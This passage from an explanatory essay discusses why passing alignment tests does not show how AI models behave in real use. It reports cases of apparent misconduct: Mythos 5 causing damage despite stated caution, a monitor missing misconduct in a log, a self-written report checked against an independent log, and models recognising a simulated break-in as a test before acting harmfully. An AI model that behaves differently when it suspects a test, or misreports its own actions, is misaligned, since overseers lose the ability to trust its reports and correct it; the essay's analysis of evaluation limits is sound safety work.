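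The limit also doesn't apply to situations missing from the test. Suppose 2% of a model's real tasks are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model misbehaves in a tenth of those. It could pass the test perfectly and still misbehave in 0.2% of its real tasks, or 20,000 of the ten million.

Developers' claims about their models are often broader than the tests behind them. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. In coding tests, it took fewer destructive actions than an older model, but those results support only a comparison of the two models on those tasks. They can't establish how a model will behave after a thousand steps in an environment that its developers have described incorrectly, and Mythos 5 later caused damage under those conditions.

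Repeating a test and changing the evidence in it can help with part of this problem. When Anthropic replayed a test, it found that one model's apparent restraint had mostly been luck. When it strengthened the signs that a target was real, it found that Mythos 5's stated caution did not reliably predict its actions.

### Reasons to generalise from tests

People who argue for a wider conclusion usually cite evidence from outside staged tests, such as the low rates of misconduct Anthropic reports from monitoring ordinary work. This evidence removes the worry that the test situations were unrepresentative, at least for the kinds of work people already give the models. But it still depends on the grader, since a monitor can also miss misconduct, as one did with the Mythos 5 log.

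Tools that examine a model's internal activity offer a different kind of evidence, but Mahran shows that they have a similar limit. If a tool gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently, but identical readings may mean either that the model treats the situations alike or that the tool lost the difference. Finding signs of deception inside a model would therefore be more informative than finding none.

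A record that the model can't influence is more useful. Mahran considers a grader who compares several records of the same event, one of which the model controls. If the grader checks that the records agree, the model can hide only what none of the other records show. The log was valuable in the billing service audit for this reason, because Claude Fable 5 wrote its report but not the log. Asking the model for a longer explanation would have added more text that it controlled.

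The strongest reason to expect a model to behave in real use as it did in a test would be that it can't tell the two apart. On Mahran's assumptions, a system must respond the same way to two situations that look identical to it, so good behaviour in one would guarantee good behaviour in the other. Anthropic's caution about its newer models fits this reasoning, because those models had recognised the simulated break-in as a simulation before taking harmful actions in it.

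Testers can make tests closely resemble real tasks, and can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested. But they judge the resemblance by what they can perceive, so a model that notices more might recognise a test from details that mean nothing to them.
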